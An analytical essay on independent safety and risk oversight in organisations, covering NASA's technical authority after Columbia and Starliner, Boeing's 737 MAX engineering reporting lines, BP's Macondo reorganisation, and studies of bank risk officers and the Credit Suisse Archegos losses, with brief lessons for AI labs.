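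NASA first opened a separate Engineering and Safety Center, which investigates technical problems on request. Its director, Ralph Roe, had been the shuttle programme's head of vehicle engineering during Columbia's last flight and had shown little concern about the foam. Roe said the new centre could stop a flight, according to Government Executive's *Safety assessments released on four NASA projects* (2004). The centre handled 49 requests in its first six months, including at least two from anonymous sources, which suggests that some staff valued being able to bypass their managers.

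After Columbia, NASA set up the Independent Technical Authority. The chief engineer held this authority and delegated parts of it to warrant holders, as the Navy does. Some warrant holders covered a system, such as the shuttle's propulsion, and others covered a technical discipline across the whole agency. They did not report to programme managers, and NASA paid for their work from a central pool. A warrant holder had the same standing as a programme manager on questions of human safety, and disagreements could go to headquarters.

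The warrant holders relied on "trusted agents" to collect and analyse information for them. These engineers often continued to work on the projects in question. NASA had protected the warrant holders from the programmes' budgets, but their safety decisions still depended on engineers who were not fully protected.

In 2005, seven members of the outside group overseeing the shuttle's return to flight doubted that NASA had changed enough. They warned that its progress on individual recommendations might give a misleading impression of accomplishment. *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report* (Crippen, Daniel and colleagues, 2005) presents these concerns separately from the group's formal assessments.

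The warrant system did not last long. In 2006 a new Administrator, Michael Griffin, began moving technical authority to the engineering departments at NASA's centres, which would exercise it together with a chief engineer assigned to each project. Disputes would go through the centre directors, who do not report to programme managers, and could reach the Administrator.

Under Griffin's design, three groups had to certify different things before a flight. The technical authority certified that the requirements were good enough for safe operation, the programme manager certified that the spacecraft met them, and the safety office certified that the manager had complied. Griffin also limited what the engineers could decide. Programmes kept control of what a mission should achieve, and only the Administrator's office could overrule them on that, which Griffin said would be "a big deal".

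The new arrangement gave technical authority to departments that already had engineers and test results. A department head may understand a fault better than a warrant holder who depends on borrowed staff. But the same departments do much of the programmes' work, and their centres may lose jobs if a programme shrinks. The redesign probably made the authority better informed but less independent of the programmes.

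### How an independent authority could fail

Before NASA replaced the warrant system, it asked researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to look for weaknesses in it. *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems* (Dulac, Leveson and colleagues, 2005) treated safety as a problem of control. In this approach, an accident can happen without any part breaking, because people and rules fail to keep a system within safe limits.

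They began with the danger that the authority was meant to prevent, which was poor engineering and management decisions that lead to an accident. They worked out what NASA would have to do to prevent it, such as basing decisions on complete information and giving dissenters a route of appeal. They then matched each requirement to the people responsible for it, which exposed some gaps and overlapping duties. Finally, they asked how each responsibility could go wrong. They found four general ways for the authority to fail:

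- It approves something unsafe.
- It blocks something safe, which harms NASA's goals and loses the authority support.
- It takes too long, which limits its influence and also loses support.
- It makes good decisions that have too little effect on what people build and how they operate it.

Applying these to every part of the organisation produced 250 specific risks. For example, the chief engineer was responsible for technical standards, which might never be written, be inadequate from the start, weaken under outside pressure or fall out of date. The researchers sorted the risks into immediate concerns, longer-term concerns and matters that ordinary procedures could handle.

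This part of the study doesn't depend on a computer. It also helps correct the idea that independence is enough, because only the first kind of failure involves an authority that approves too readily. An authority could refuse often and still fail if managers started ignoring it.

The researchers then built a simulation of how the risks might develop over time. It linked nine smaller models, covering matters such as launch rates, staffing, the shuttle's age and the resources for safety work, so that changes in one affected the others. For example, a run of successful launches made managers more complacent, so they moved money away from safety, and the quality of safety analysis fell. Accidents usually came much later, so the cuts seemed harmless for years.

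The researchers ran the model 200 times, randomly varying the assumptions about the authority by up to 30% either way. In more than three-quarters of the runs, the authority succeeded. Its credibility rose quickly, declined slowly as people became complacent, then levelled off, and risk stayed low for a long time. In the other runs, its credibility rose and then collapsed. Risk climbed, accidents became frequent, and overwhelmed staff issued many waivers to keep the shuttle flying. Safety funding increased after the accidents, but by then the authority had lost too much credibility to use the money well.

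An invented example shows how similar starting points can lead to such different results. Suppose an authority's credibility is scored from 0 to 100. Above 40, good engineers want to join and their work raises the score further, while below 40 they leave. Each year the gap between the score and 40 grows by half. An authority that starts at 44 rises to 46, 49 and 53.5 over three years, while one that starts at 36 falls to 34, 31 and 26.5.

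The result depends entirely on the assumed threshold. If it were 30, both authorities would rise. The MIT model is far more elaborate, but its results, like those of any simulation, follow from its assumptions. The figure of three-quarters is therefore the share of successes within a range of assumptions that the researchers chose, not an estimate of the chance that NASA's authority would succeed.

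*Demonstration of a New Dynamic Approach to Risk Analysis* (Dulac, Owens and colleagues, 2007) explains that many of those assumptions came from Nancy Leveson's long experience with NASA and from reports on past accidents. A model built partly from the Challenger and Columbia reports will tend to reproduce the decline those reports describe. The simulation also covered about 83 years, far longer than the shuttle flew. The 2005 paper describes a serious incident about 70 years into the successful runs and links it to ageing equipment. The 2007 report says the researchers inserted an incident near the end themselves, so it can't count as a prediction.

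The warning signs identified with the model are more useful, because an organisation can check them. In the simulation, waivers piled up only after risk had started to rise. The number of problems under investigation rose at the same time as risk, so it gave an earlier warning. However, a low number could also mean that nobody was reporting problems. The researchers also proposed watching whether the best engineers still wanted to work for the authority. People inside an organisation often know which jobs have lost influence before any report shows it.

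The 2007 study extended the approach to NASA's programme for new spacecraft, using interviews with 44 employees. In that model, heavy schedule pressure shortened development by less than 2% but made the finished system much less safe, partly because tired staff made mistakes that others had to correct. Giving safety staff more power greatly improved safety and slightly increased cost and delay. These results are plausible, but they too depend on assumptions about how people respond to pressure. NASA also replaced the warrant holders too soon to test the earlier model against their long-term record.

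### Dissent over Starliner

A more recent test of NASA's system came in June 2024, when Boeing's Starliner capsule carried astronauts for the first time. Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams expected to spend about eight days in space. As they approached the International Space Station, five of the capsule's thrusters stopped working. Starliner was also leaking helium, which it used to push fuel to the thrusters.

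The crew docked safely, and engineers spent the summer arguing about whether Starliner could bring the astronauts home. Boeing believed it could. NASA's engineers could not predict confidently enough how the thrusters would behave, and in August the agency's officials voted unanimously to bring the capsule back empty. It landed safely in September, and the astronauts returned in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025.

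In this case the engineers did not have to prove that the thrusters would fail, because doubt was enough to keep the crew off the spacecraft. The empty capsule's safe landing doesn't show that the engineers were wrong, since a risk can be too high for a crew even if the flight would usually end well. NASA also had options that Columbia's managers lacked, because the astronauts could wait on the station for months and another company could bring them home.

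NASA's investigation, released in February 2026, was much more critical of how the agency had reached the decision. Staff described heated meetings, and some felt that managers had dismissed views that did not fit the outcome they wanted. Administrator Jared Isaacman said that NASA's wish to have two companies able to carry astronauts had influenced engineering and operational decisions. Dissent had passed the last of the four stages on the most important question, whether to put the crew back on board, but some dissenters had a bad experience, which could make others less willing to speak up next time.

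NASA also classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, more than a year after the flight ended. Isaacman said concern for the programme's reputation had influenced the earlier decision not to classify it that way. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel had criticised the delay because a formal declaration would have made it clearer who was responsible for investigating and deciding what to do. The Columbia board had wanted an independent authority to make this kind of classification, so that a programme's interests could not affect it.

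## Taking engineers out of the business line: Boeing and BP

NASA reorganised its technical authorities several times, but without the commercial pressure that Boeing and BP faced when they made a similar change. Both companies moved engineers out of a reporting line led by managers with cost and schedule targets. Boeing did this in 2019, after two of its airliners crashed, and BP in early 2010, shortly before one of its wells blew out in the Gulf of Mexico.

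### Who Boeing's engineers answered to

Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with a new Airbus model. One MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both cases a faulty sensor caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

Engineers on the 737 MAX programme answered mainly to its business leaders and had a weaker link to Boeing's chief engineer. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that Keith Leverkuhn, the programme's general manager, had schedule countdown clocks installed in the room where senior managers held technical reviews. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, was also the deputy programme manager, so he was responsible for both the design and the schedule. Boeing gave him restricted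 stock options when the aircraft made its first flight.

Boeing also wanted airlines to be able to move pilots to the MAX without simulator training, which made some safety features unattractive. One was synthetic airspeed, which estimates an aircraft's speed from other data if the usual instruments fail and can help reveal a faulty sensor. The 787 already had it, but in 2013 a Boeing technical pilot warned that making it standard on the MAX would probably jeopardise the training goal. An engineer later complained that managers had rejected the idea three times because of cost and training. The feature might have given the Indonesian crew another clue, but the Ethiopian crew identified the sensor fault without it and still crashed.

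Boeing employees also did much of the certification work for the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). About 1,500 of them were "authorised representatives", who checked designs and tests on the FAA's behalf while Boeing paid and supervised them. The FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 staff, including 24 engineers. The FAA had previously appointed such people itself, and each dealt directly with a contact there. Under the new system, Boeing appointed them, and its managers and advisers passed questions to the FAA. This saved the FAA time, but it heard less from the people doing the checks.

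In November 2016 Boeing surveyed these representatives, and more than 520 replied. Of those, 39% reported undue pressure, most of them more than once, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. Boeing's chief executive later pointed out that 97% understood how to report pressure, but people may know the procedure and still be afraid to use it.

### One engineer's question about a sensor

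The MAX had two sensors that measured the angle of attack (AOA), the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one on each flight. In December 2015 an engineer who was also an authorised representative emailed colleagues to ask whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA sensor failures" or whether something checked the reading.

The question became more important in March 2016, when Boeing expanded MCAS to work at lower speeds because test pilots had found that the MAX handled poorly near a stall at low speed. Boeing also raised the limit on how far the software could move the horizontal stabiliser, a control surface on the tail, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

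On 13 June a test pilot found MCAS working against him as he tried to adjust the aircraft's balance. The engineer who had asked about the sensor studied the flight data and recommended using Boeing's formal process for resolving problems. Two days later another engineer asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty. A colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately, which it did not do in either crash. Another engineer who raised concerns was told that the problem probably wasn't a safety matter, although a pilot might fight the software and leave the aircraft badly out of balance.

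At a review meeting on 22 June, participants concluded that other systems would also react to a faulty sensor and that MCAS would have a small effect by comparison. They decided that Boeing did not need to redesign MCAS, and planned some minor changes and no further flight tests.

Boeing already had evidence that should have made it cautious. In a 2012 simulator session, one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond when the stabiliser moved without a command, and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. At least four authorised representatives prepared, approved or received documents that mentioned the slow response. The House Transportation Committee found no sign that any of them told the FAA, and Boeing held that the rules did not require them to.

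The concern therefore passed the first two stages of being heard, because the engineer raised it and it reached people who could change the software. Their answer relied partly on a mistake about how MCAS worked and on a doubtful assumption about pilots. Boeing told the committee that its experts and pilots had judged that crews could manage the fault with well-understood techniques.

In the published emails, no business manager overrules the engineer. Other technical staff answered the question, so giving them a different boss might not have changed the result. Requiring Boeing to get the agreement of an independent reviewer who knew about the simulator test might have helped more.

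The emails were written before the crashes, but the committee's staff chose them with hindsight from an estimated 600,000 pages. Democratic staff wrote the report, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*.

### The new reporting line

In 2019 a committee of Boeing's board reviewed how the company designed aircraft, and the board adopted its recommendations. All engineers would report up to the chief engineer, who reported directly to the chief executive. A new product safety organisation would answer to both the chief engineer and a permanent safety committee of the board. In 2021 Boeing also separated the office that managed the authorised representatives from its design engineers and business units.

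Under this arrangement, a 737 engineer who questions a sensor should no longer depend on the programme's managers for promotion. If those managers object to a repair, the chief engineer can argue the engineer's case to the chief executive.

This helps less if the chief engineer is also in a hurry. The product safety staff report to the chief engineer, who is in charge of design, so they may be reluctant to criticise a design that the chief engineer has approved. They can also raise concerns through their link to the board, if they feel able to.

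### The 2024 expert panel

In a 2020 law, Congress ordered an outside review of these changes. The resulting report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, came out in February 2024. The panel included specialists from NASA and the FAA. Over about a year, the panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and analysed seven surveys by the company and two unions. It also held more than 250 interviews of at least an hour each with Boeing and FAA staff, from production workers to senior executives.

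The panel concluded that Boeing's restructuring had reduced the opportunities to interfere with unit members, as Boeing now called the authorised representatives, or to retaliate against them. But managers could still affect unit members' pay and their ranking for unpaid leave. Some unit members said managers had treated them differently or given them assignments they had not asked for because they had raised concerns.

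Some engineers in this group still reported to their old supervisors and had little or no contact with the new ones, despite what the panel called the "on paper" change. Boeing's written procedures also still described the old structure. Boeing's yearly review of these engineers' work for the FAA involved their company supervisors, who had authority over their pay and careers. An engineer who rejected a design might therefore worry about what the supervisor would say in the review.

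Fear of retaliation also affected ordinary safety reports. Boeing had launched a confidential reporting system called Speak Up in 2019, but employees doubted that it would keep them anonymous and preferred to tell their managers. Boeing did not consistently record the reports managers received, so it could miss patterns in them. A manager could also investigate a report from their own part of the company while deciding the pay of the people involved.

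The panel's evidence establishes that fear of retaliation persisted, but the panel gave no figure for how many people felt it, so we can't tell whether the 39% from 2016 had risen or fallen. Some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, which may have made them more guarded. When the panel asked Boeing for measurements of whether its reforms for unit members were working, Boeing provided none.

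Executive pay had changed only a little. Product safety accounted for about 4% of the annual bonus for 2022. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model suggests that a reward this small will probably do little if a manager can earn much more by working on something else.

The panel also found problems at the regulator. FAA employees described cases where their managers made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the FAA's oversight team and Boeing's unit members, without consulting either. Protecting engineers from pressure inside the company is of limited use if the company can go to managers at the regulator to have them overruled.

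### The door plug and later reviews

On 5 January 2024, shortly before the panel reported, a door plug filling an unused exit blew out of a 737 MAX flown by Alaska Airlines. Everyone aboard survived. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, found that workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, had opened the plug so that some rivets could be repaired, then closed it without refitting the four bolts that held it in place. Nobody had created the required record of the plug's removal, so no inspector knew to check the bolts.

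In June 2025, the board blamed Boeing for not giving factory staff adequate training, guidance and oversight, and also criticised the FAA's oversight. The accident did not result from a manager overruling a design engineer, so it is weak evidence of whether the 2019 change improved design decisions. It does show how much the change left out, because factory staff also work under schedule pressure.

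Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the same factory, had warned about that pressure in June 2018. He wrote to the head of the 737 programme that workers were exhausted and that production should pause. They met five weeks later. Pierson told the House Transportation Committee that when he said the military would halt work in such conditions, the programme head answered that "the military isn't a profit-making organization". Pierson retired early. After the first crash he wrote directly to the chief executive and the whole board, but he said that no board member replied. The committee found no evidence that the production problems he described had caused either crash.

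In September 2024, the FAA accepted all 53 of the expert panel's recommendations and said it was tracking each one (FAA, *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations*, 2024). A year later, it proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged, among other things, that a Boeing employee had pressed a unit member to approve a 737 MAX to meet the company's delivery schedule, even though the member had already decided that the aircraft did not meet the standards.

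If the allegation is correct, a unit member was independent enough to reach an unwelcome conclusion, but the new structure did not stop a colleague from trying to change that conclusion. The FAA has nevertheless regained some confidence in Boeing. In 2025 it renewed for three years Boeing's authority to certify work on the agency's behalf, and that autumn it let Boeing resume issuing some of the final safety certificates for new aircraft.

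### BP's reorganisation before the blowout

BP was drilling the Macondo well from the Deepwater Horizon, a rig it had hired from Transocean. On 20 April 2010, oil and gas surged up the well and exploded. Eleven people died, and the well leaked for 87 days.

Until early 2010, the engineers who designed a BP well in the Gulf and the managers who ran the drilling answered to the same operations manager. BP then gave the engineers their own line of managers, and the two lines met only at the vice-president in charge of drilling for the region. In principle, this protected the engineers from a manager who wanted to save a day of rig time.

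A dispute in the last week of drilling shows what happened in practice. BP was about to line the well with steel pipe and pump cement around it. The rig had six suitable centralisers, devices that keep the pipe in the middle of the hole so that the cement can surround it evenly. Halliburton, the cement contractor, ran a computer model that indicated a risk of gas leaking through the cement, and its engineer recommended 21 centralisers.

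Gregg Walz, an engineering manager, arranged for a helicopter to take 15 more centralisers to the rig. John Guide, who managed the well's operations from shore, objected when he found out. He believed that the new centralisers were the wrong type and might come apart in the well, and that fitting them would take ten hours. Walz gave way, and the crew used six. BP later found that the extra centralisers were the right type. Investigators could not establish whether using them would have prevented the blowout.

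The next day, 17 April, Guide emailed his boss, David Sims. He complained that constant late changes were causing chaos and that engineering managers were paranoid. He also asked, "What is my authority?" He wrote that since the separation of engineering and operations, he did not know what he could and couldn't do.

Guide had just persuaded an engineering manager to reverse a decision, so this is weak evidence that the engineers had become too powerful. Walz could order more centralisers and Guide could get the order dropped, but neither seems to have had clear responsibility for deciding whether six were enough.

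The reorganisation probably did not cause the blowout by itself. On the evening of the explosion, BP's supervisors and Transocean's crew misread a pressure test that should have alerted them to a leak in the well. BP had no rule requiring them to consult an engineer on shore about confusing results, and a separate engineering line can help only if staff consult it.

### BP's central safety function

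Bob Dudley became BP's chief executive in October 2010 and set up a new division, Safety and Operational Risk. Its head, Mark Bly, reported directly to Dudley and had led BP's internal investigation of the blowout. The division set common standards and audited whether BP's businesses followed them. It also placed its own specialists in the businesses and had the power to intervene in the businesses' technical work.

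Business managers remained responsible for running their operations safely. If a specialist at a refinery told the manager there that a pump did not meet the company's standard, the manager would have to deal with it. If the manager refused, the specialist could report the problem through a separate line to the chief executive. BP also moved its drilling work worldwide into a single wells organisation, so the heads of regional businesses had less influence over drilling standards.

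By its own count, BP had 74 of the most serious leaks and similar process failures in 2011 and 20 in 2013. But BP also sold many of its operations in those years, including the Texas City refinery, where one of its worst accidents had happened. It had also paid out heavily for the disaster, and regulators were watching it closely, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the new division.

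### Does structure create culture?

In *Organising for Safety* (2019), Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who wrote books about both the Texas City and Gulf disasters, makes a general argument for changes like BP's. Hopkins thinks companies start in the wrong place when they respond to an accident by trying to change attitudes through slogans and training, as they often do. He treats culture as the way people in an organisation usually do things, which depends largely on what their leaders reward and pay attention to. An organisation's structure affects which problems those leaders hear about.

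If a refinery manager has to meet a cost target and also decides safety engineers' promotions, engineers who ask for expensive repairs may be passed over, and their colleagues will notice. After a few years, new engineers learn to ask for less, even if nobody tells them to. If the engineers answer to a senior safety executive instead, asking for repairs can help their careers. Hopkins therefore wants specialists in major hazards to report to the top of the company without going through the managers who earn its profits.

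BP's history before 2010 gives this argument some support. The company had given its business heads a lot of freedom and judged them mainly on results. In 2005 an explosion at the Texas City refinery killed 15 people. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, later found serious safety weaknesses at all five of BP's US refineries.

But the Baker panel also found that each refinery had its own safety culture, so the company's structure can't fully explain those cultures. Hopkins could reply that BP's decentralised structure allowed them to differ. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because both shared and varied cultures could then count as evidence for it.

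Boeing is a more awkward case for Hopkins, because some engineers still treated their old supervisors as their bosses four years after the company changed its structure in 2019. Those supervisors still influenced pay, so it seems largely right to say that Boeing had not really changed the structure. This suggests checking who decides promotions before consulting an organisation chart. But habits and loyalties can also outlast a complete change of managers, at least for a while.

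Others put more weight on contracts. Transocean employed most of the people on the Deepwater Horizon, and Halliburton designed and pumped the cement. BP paid roughly half a million dollars a day for the rig alone, and the well was about six weeks late and $58 million over budget. Some of Halliburton's laboratory tests had suggested the cement mixture would be unstable, but Halliburton did not clearly warn BP. No change to BP's internal reporting lines could have given Halliburton's staff a reason to deliver bad news. BP could have given them one through the contract, for example by requiring test results before Halliburton pumped the cement. BP would still have needed an engineer with the time to read the results and the authority to delay the job.

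### When a split makes responsibility clearer

BP could have divided the decision about the centralisers more clearly by writing down that engineering set the minimum number and operations decided when to run the pipe. Guide would then have needed a waiver to use six. He could have made the same argument about the new parts, and Walz might well have agreed with him. But Walz would have had to say explicitly that the well was safe enough with six, or ask for a delay while someone checked the parts. Both men would also have known who made the final decision.

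A split is more likely to blur responsibility when people get new managers but are not told who now makes which decisions. The danger is greater in the middle of a difficult job, when staff have little time to work out new rules. BP could have kept the old arrangement at Macondo until the crew had finished the well. Boeing had more time because it made its change after the MAX design was complete, but the change left many engineers formally reporting to one manager while another influenced their pay.

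In June 2016, Boeing's technical staff agreed among themselves that a faulty sensor did not matter much. Clear responsibility would not have been enough, because someone also needed to challenge that conclusion. The engineer who first asked about the sensor was one of the FAA's representatives, but no rule required anyone to pass the question on to the FAA.

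## Where bank risk officers report, and how their banks fared

Boeing and BP each changed their reporting lines once, and nobody can know how either would have fared without the change. With banks, researchers can compare many firms. Many banks have a chief risk officer, who judges how much the bank could lose and tries to keep that within limits. Some of these officers report to the chief executive and others to the board. The financial crisis of 2007–08 hit all the banks at about the same time, and researchers can use their detailed public accounts and daily share prices to compare how banks with each arrangement fared.

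### Reporting to the board or to the chief executive

In *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) collected information on how 372 US banks were organised in 2006. They measured the return on each bank's shares from July 2007 to December 2008, and its profits for 2007 and 2008 as a percentage of shareholders' equity.

The risk officer's reporting line could be established for only 85 of the banks, mostly large ones. At seven of these, the officer reported directly to the board, and at six, to the chief executive. The rest had no chief risk officer or had one who reported to someone else. Before the crisis, most banks had only a head of risk, who usually reported to the chief financial officer.

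Shares in the 85 banks lost 26% on average. After adjusting for size, capital, lending and other differences, Aebi and colleagues found that banks whose risk officer reported to the board returned about 24 percentage points more than the rest, while those whose risk officer reported to the chief executive returned about 28 points less. Profits were also 9.5 points higher in the first group and 16.6 points lower in the second.

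These differences are very large, but they come from only 13 banks. If one of the seven had done 70 points better for some unrelated reason, its group's average would have risen by ten points. Oddly, banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive also did worse than a group of banks that mostly had no risk officer at the top. Banks that were already taking more risk may have been more likely to create the post, and hiring a risk officer probably didn't cause the losses.

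Other signs of attention to risk mattered less. Having the risk officer on the bank's executive board made no clear difference to share returns. Banks with a board risk committee had lower returns than banks without one, unless the committee met often. In the main estimate, the committee had to meet more than six times a year for its bank to do better, and the average committee met about four times.

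### The standing of the risk officer

Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, measured how much influence risk staff were likely to have. They studied the 74 largest publicly listed US bank holding companies, which held 78% of the banking system's assets, and built a risk management index from five questions:

- Does the bank have a chief risk officer?
- Is that officer among its five best-paid executives?
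- How does the officer's pay compare with the chief executive's?
- Do the directors who oversee risk have banking experience?
- How often does their committee meet?

The index does not record whom the risk officer reports to. A well-paid officer under the chief executive could score highly, although banks with that reporting line did worst in the other study. The two results therefore don't confirm each other directly, but both fit the idea that a risk officer needs enough standing to influence decisions.

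Banks with a high score in 2006 went into the crisis with less exposure to risky mortgage securities, traded fewer derivatives and had fewer bad loans. In the 2010 draft, their shares did only slightly better than other banks' shares. Bank supervisors had reported that firms with strong risk staff began to act in 2006, while they could still sell mortgage securities fairly easily. A risk officer's correct warning may be much less useful if the bank accepts it a year later.

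Ellul and Yerramilli also followed the banks from 2000 to 2008. One measure was tail risk, the average loss on a bank's shares on the stock market's worst 5% of days. A rise of one standard deviation in the index was followed by a fall of 0.62 standard deviations in tail risk the next year. If both measures followed a bell curve, a bank that rose from the middle of the index to the top sixth would move from the middle to roughly the safest quarter on tail risk.

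In a later version of the paper covering 1995 to 2010, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) found that banks with higher scores also earned more on their assets. This suggests that strong risk staff did not get their results by turning away profitable business.

### Executives who were there before the chief executive

A chief executive's other subordinates may also act as a check. In *Bottom-Up Corporate Governance*, Landier, Sauvagnat and colleagues (2013) counted top executives as independent if they had joined the firm before the current chief executive was appointed. These executives still work for the chief executive but owe that person less. Firms with a smaller share of independent executives were less profitable, and their shareholders earned less after large acquisitions.

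This is roughly what the theory of useful dissent, developed by three of the same economists, predicts. But length of service is a crude measure of willingness to object, since executives can also keep their jobs for decades by agreeing with each boss. Aebi and colleagues tried a similar measure for directors, the share who had joined the board before the chief executive took office. In the 55 banks with the necessary data, that share had no clear relation to performance in the crisis.

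### Did cautious banks choose stronger risk officers?

A cautious bank may avoid risky mortgages and also hire a powerful risk officer. The bank would then do well in a crisis even if the officer had changed nothing. Conversely, if banks in risky lines of business hire the most powerful risk officers, comparing banks will make those officers look less useful than they are.

Aebi and colleagues used reporting lines from 2006, so losses in the crisis that followed can't have caused them. The result held when they controlled for each bank's share performance in the 1998 financial crisis, a rough measure of its lasting habits. But they acknowledged that they had no valid instrument, meaning something that affected the reporting line but was otherwise unrelated to the bank's performance. Their study therefore can't separate the effect of the reporting line from the effect of the kind of bank that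 chose it.

Ellul and Yerramilli also compared each bank with itself over time. Suppose a bank promotes its risk officer in 2003 and its tail risk falls in 2004. A long-standing cautious culture can't explain the fall, but a new chief executive who both promoted the risk officer and sold risky assets could. To deal with such changes, Ellul and Yerramilli used each bank's risk and other characteristics from at least three years earlier to predict its current index score. The link between higher scores and lower risk remained. This method works only if the older figures have no separate connection with current risk, which is hard to guarantee when a bank's habits change slowly.

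Landier and colleagues found that their results held after they accounted for board independence and shareholders' rights, but other explanations remain possible. A chief executive brought in to rescue a struggling firm may replace its senior team, so low profits could explain the lack of long-serving executives. This explanation fits the acquisition results less well, because they concern particular decisions made under the current chief executive.

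In a later study, *Why do bank boards have risk committees?*, Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2021) found that setting up a board risk committee did not reduce a bank's risk on average. They argue that a committee can still be valuable, and many large banks created one before the law required it. For example, a committee might help a bank take the amount of risk it intends to take, which need not be less than before. The study did not test reporting lines, so it doesn't contradict the findings on them, but it suggests that adding risk oversight does not always reduce risk.

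The Dodd-Frank Act, the main US law passed in response to the crisis, now requires large banks to have a risk committee and a chief risk officer who reports to both that committee and the chief executive. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Function on Bank Risk* points out that a bank might comply and still treat the rules as a nuisance. A risk officer appointed because the law requires it may have less influence than one whose bank chose to make the appointment.

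### Archegos and the separate risk unit at Credit Suisse

The Swiss bank Credit Suisse had a risk unit formally independent of its traders, but the bank still lost about $5.5 billion on one client in March 2021. The client, Archegos Capital Management, invested the fortune of former hedge fund manager Bill Hwang and had brought the bank $16 million in revenue in 2020.

Archegos bet on shares through swaps with banks. The bank paid Archegos if a share rose, and Archegos paid the bank if it fell. The bank normally bought the shares to offset what it might owe, and took a deposit, called margin, in case Archegos could not pay. If a client with a $100 million position and a 20% deposit defaults after the shares fall by 15%, the bank sells the shares for $85 million and the deposit covers the $15 million loss. With a 7.5% deposit, the bank would lose $7.5 million.

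In 2019 Credit Suisse cut Archegos's standard deposit on swaps from about 20% to 7.5%, after Archegos said another bank required less. The deposits were also fixed in dollars, so they covered a smaller share of each position as prices rose.

Two groups of risk staff at Credit Suisse monitored the Archegos account. One was part of the business that served Archegos, and the group's head reported to the head of that business. When the group's head died in 2020, the business appointed a sales executive who had handled the Archegos account and had never worked in risk. The other group, Credit Risk Management, was independent and set limits on how much the bank could lose if Archegos failed. Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), which a law firm prepared for a committee of directors, describes how the bank handled breaches of those limits.

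| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | The estimated loss in a market crash reached $828 million, against a limit of $250 million | Staff discussed higher deposits, but the talks trailed off |
| September 2020 | The estimated loss was still far over the limit | The risk unit agreed to assume a milder crash, and Archegos still exceeded the limit |
| Late September 2020 | A new oversight committee reviewed Archegos | The committee set no deadline for ending the breaches |
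| Early 2021 | The risk unit downgraded Archegos's credit rating | The risk unit doubled the limit to $500 million |
| 8 March 2021 | Archegos's swap positions were four times as large as the next client's | The committee decided to ask for $250 million if talks stalled, but the bank never collected it |

In September 2020, the analyst who covered Archegos for the independent unit told his supervisor that he no longer trusted the business's own risk team to stand up to colleagues, and the supervisor agreed. In February 2021 he warned that Archegos probably held the same shares through other banks. If those banks all demanded larger deposits, Archegos might have to sell everything at once. His unit suggested asking Archegos for another $1 billion. The business refused because this was "pretty much asking them to move their business", and the bank settled for $500 million.

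The bank had a contractual right to demand larger deposits on three days' notice, but never used it. Commercial concerns also influenced risk staff, who supported a temporary increase in one limit partly because a sudden demand might damage the relationship with Archegos. Between 11 and 19 March, both risk groups approved payments to Archegos totalling $2.4 billion for gains on shares that had risen, while Archegos was ignoring a proposal to raise its deposits.

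The unit was also not fully independent in practice. Its analysts could see a client's total holdings but not the individual positions, and they had to ask the business to run any special test. NASA's safety staff similarly relied on the shuttle programme's analysis.

The oversight committee could escalate a case to the head of the investment bank only if its members disagreed. The risk unit had accepted the business's mild remedies, so there was no disagreement to escalate. The head of the investment bank and the group's chief risk officer both recalled first hearing of Archegos on the evening of 24 March, when Archegos told the bank it could not pay. By then it made no difference whether the chief risk officer reported to the board or to the chief executive. Studying reporting lines at the top of a bank can't reveal a concern that stops several levels below.

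The investigators concluded that the bank had the necessary controls, and they mostly blamed poor management, thin staffing and a weak risk culture. That seems to understate the role of the bank's structure, which included both the escalation rule and the risk unit's reliance on the business for tests. But structure can't be the whole explanation, because Archegos told the risk unit that its other banks required higher deposits and adjusted them as its positions changed, and those banks presumably had separate risk units too.

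Lara Warner, the chief risk officer until April 2021, may also have weakened the unit. In *How Credit Suisse rolled the dice on risk management — and lost*, a 2021 Financial Times article on Swissinfo, current and former staff said she had pushed risk staff to be "more commercial" and removed more than 20 senior managers. She had also overruled risk managers to approve a $160 million loan to Greensill Capital, a finance company that soon collapsed. The sources were unnamed, and Warner and the bank declined to comment. If they were right, risk staff reported separately from the business, but to someone who shared its aims.

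### What carries over to technical hazards

Credit Suisse could estimate its possible loss in dollars and compare it with a written limit. Staff who wanted to keep the client still found reasons to doubt the figures, soften the test and raise the limit. An AI lab has no comparable figure for the chance that a model will help someone attack a hospital, so its managers would probably find a breach even easier to explain away.

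Banks also get more chances to learn from failures they can survive. Credit Suisse lost $214 million on another hedge fund, Malachite, a year before Archegos. Its auditors identified several of the same faults, including fixed deposits and a slow response to breached limits, but the bank did not correct them for Archegos. A lab may have no survivable failure of the same kind to learn from.

Technical disasters are also too rare for researchers to copy the bank studies directly. Suppose there were 85 AI labs, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The chance of seeing none over 18 months, the period that Aebi and colleagues studied, would be 88%. If better reporting lines halved each lab's risk, that chance would rise to 94%, a difference too small to detect by counting catastrophes. Researchers would have to count smaller incidents, but those are only counted if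 people report them, and they may have different causes from catastrophes.

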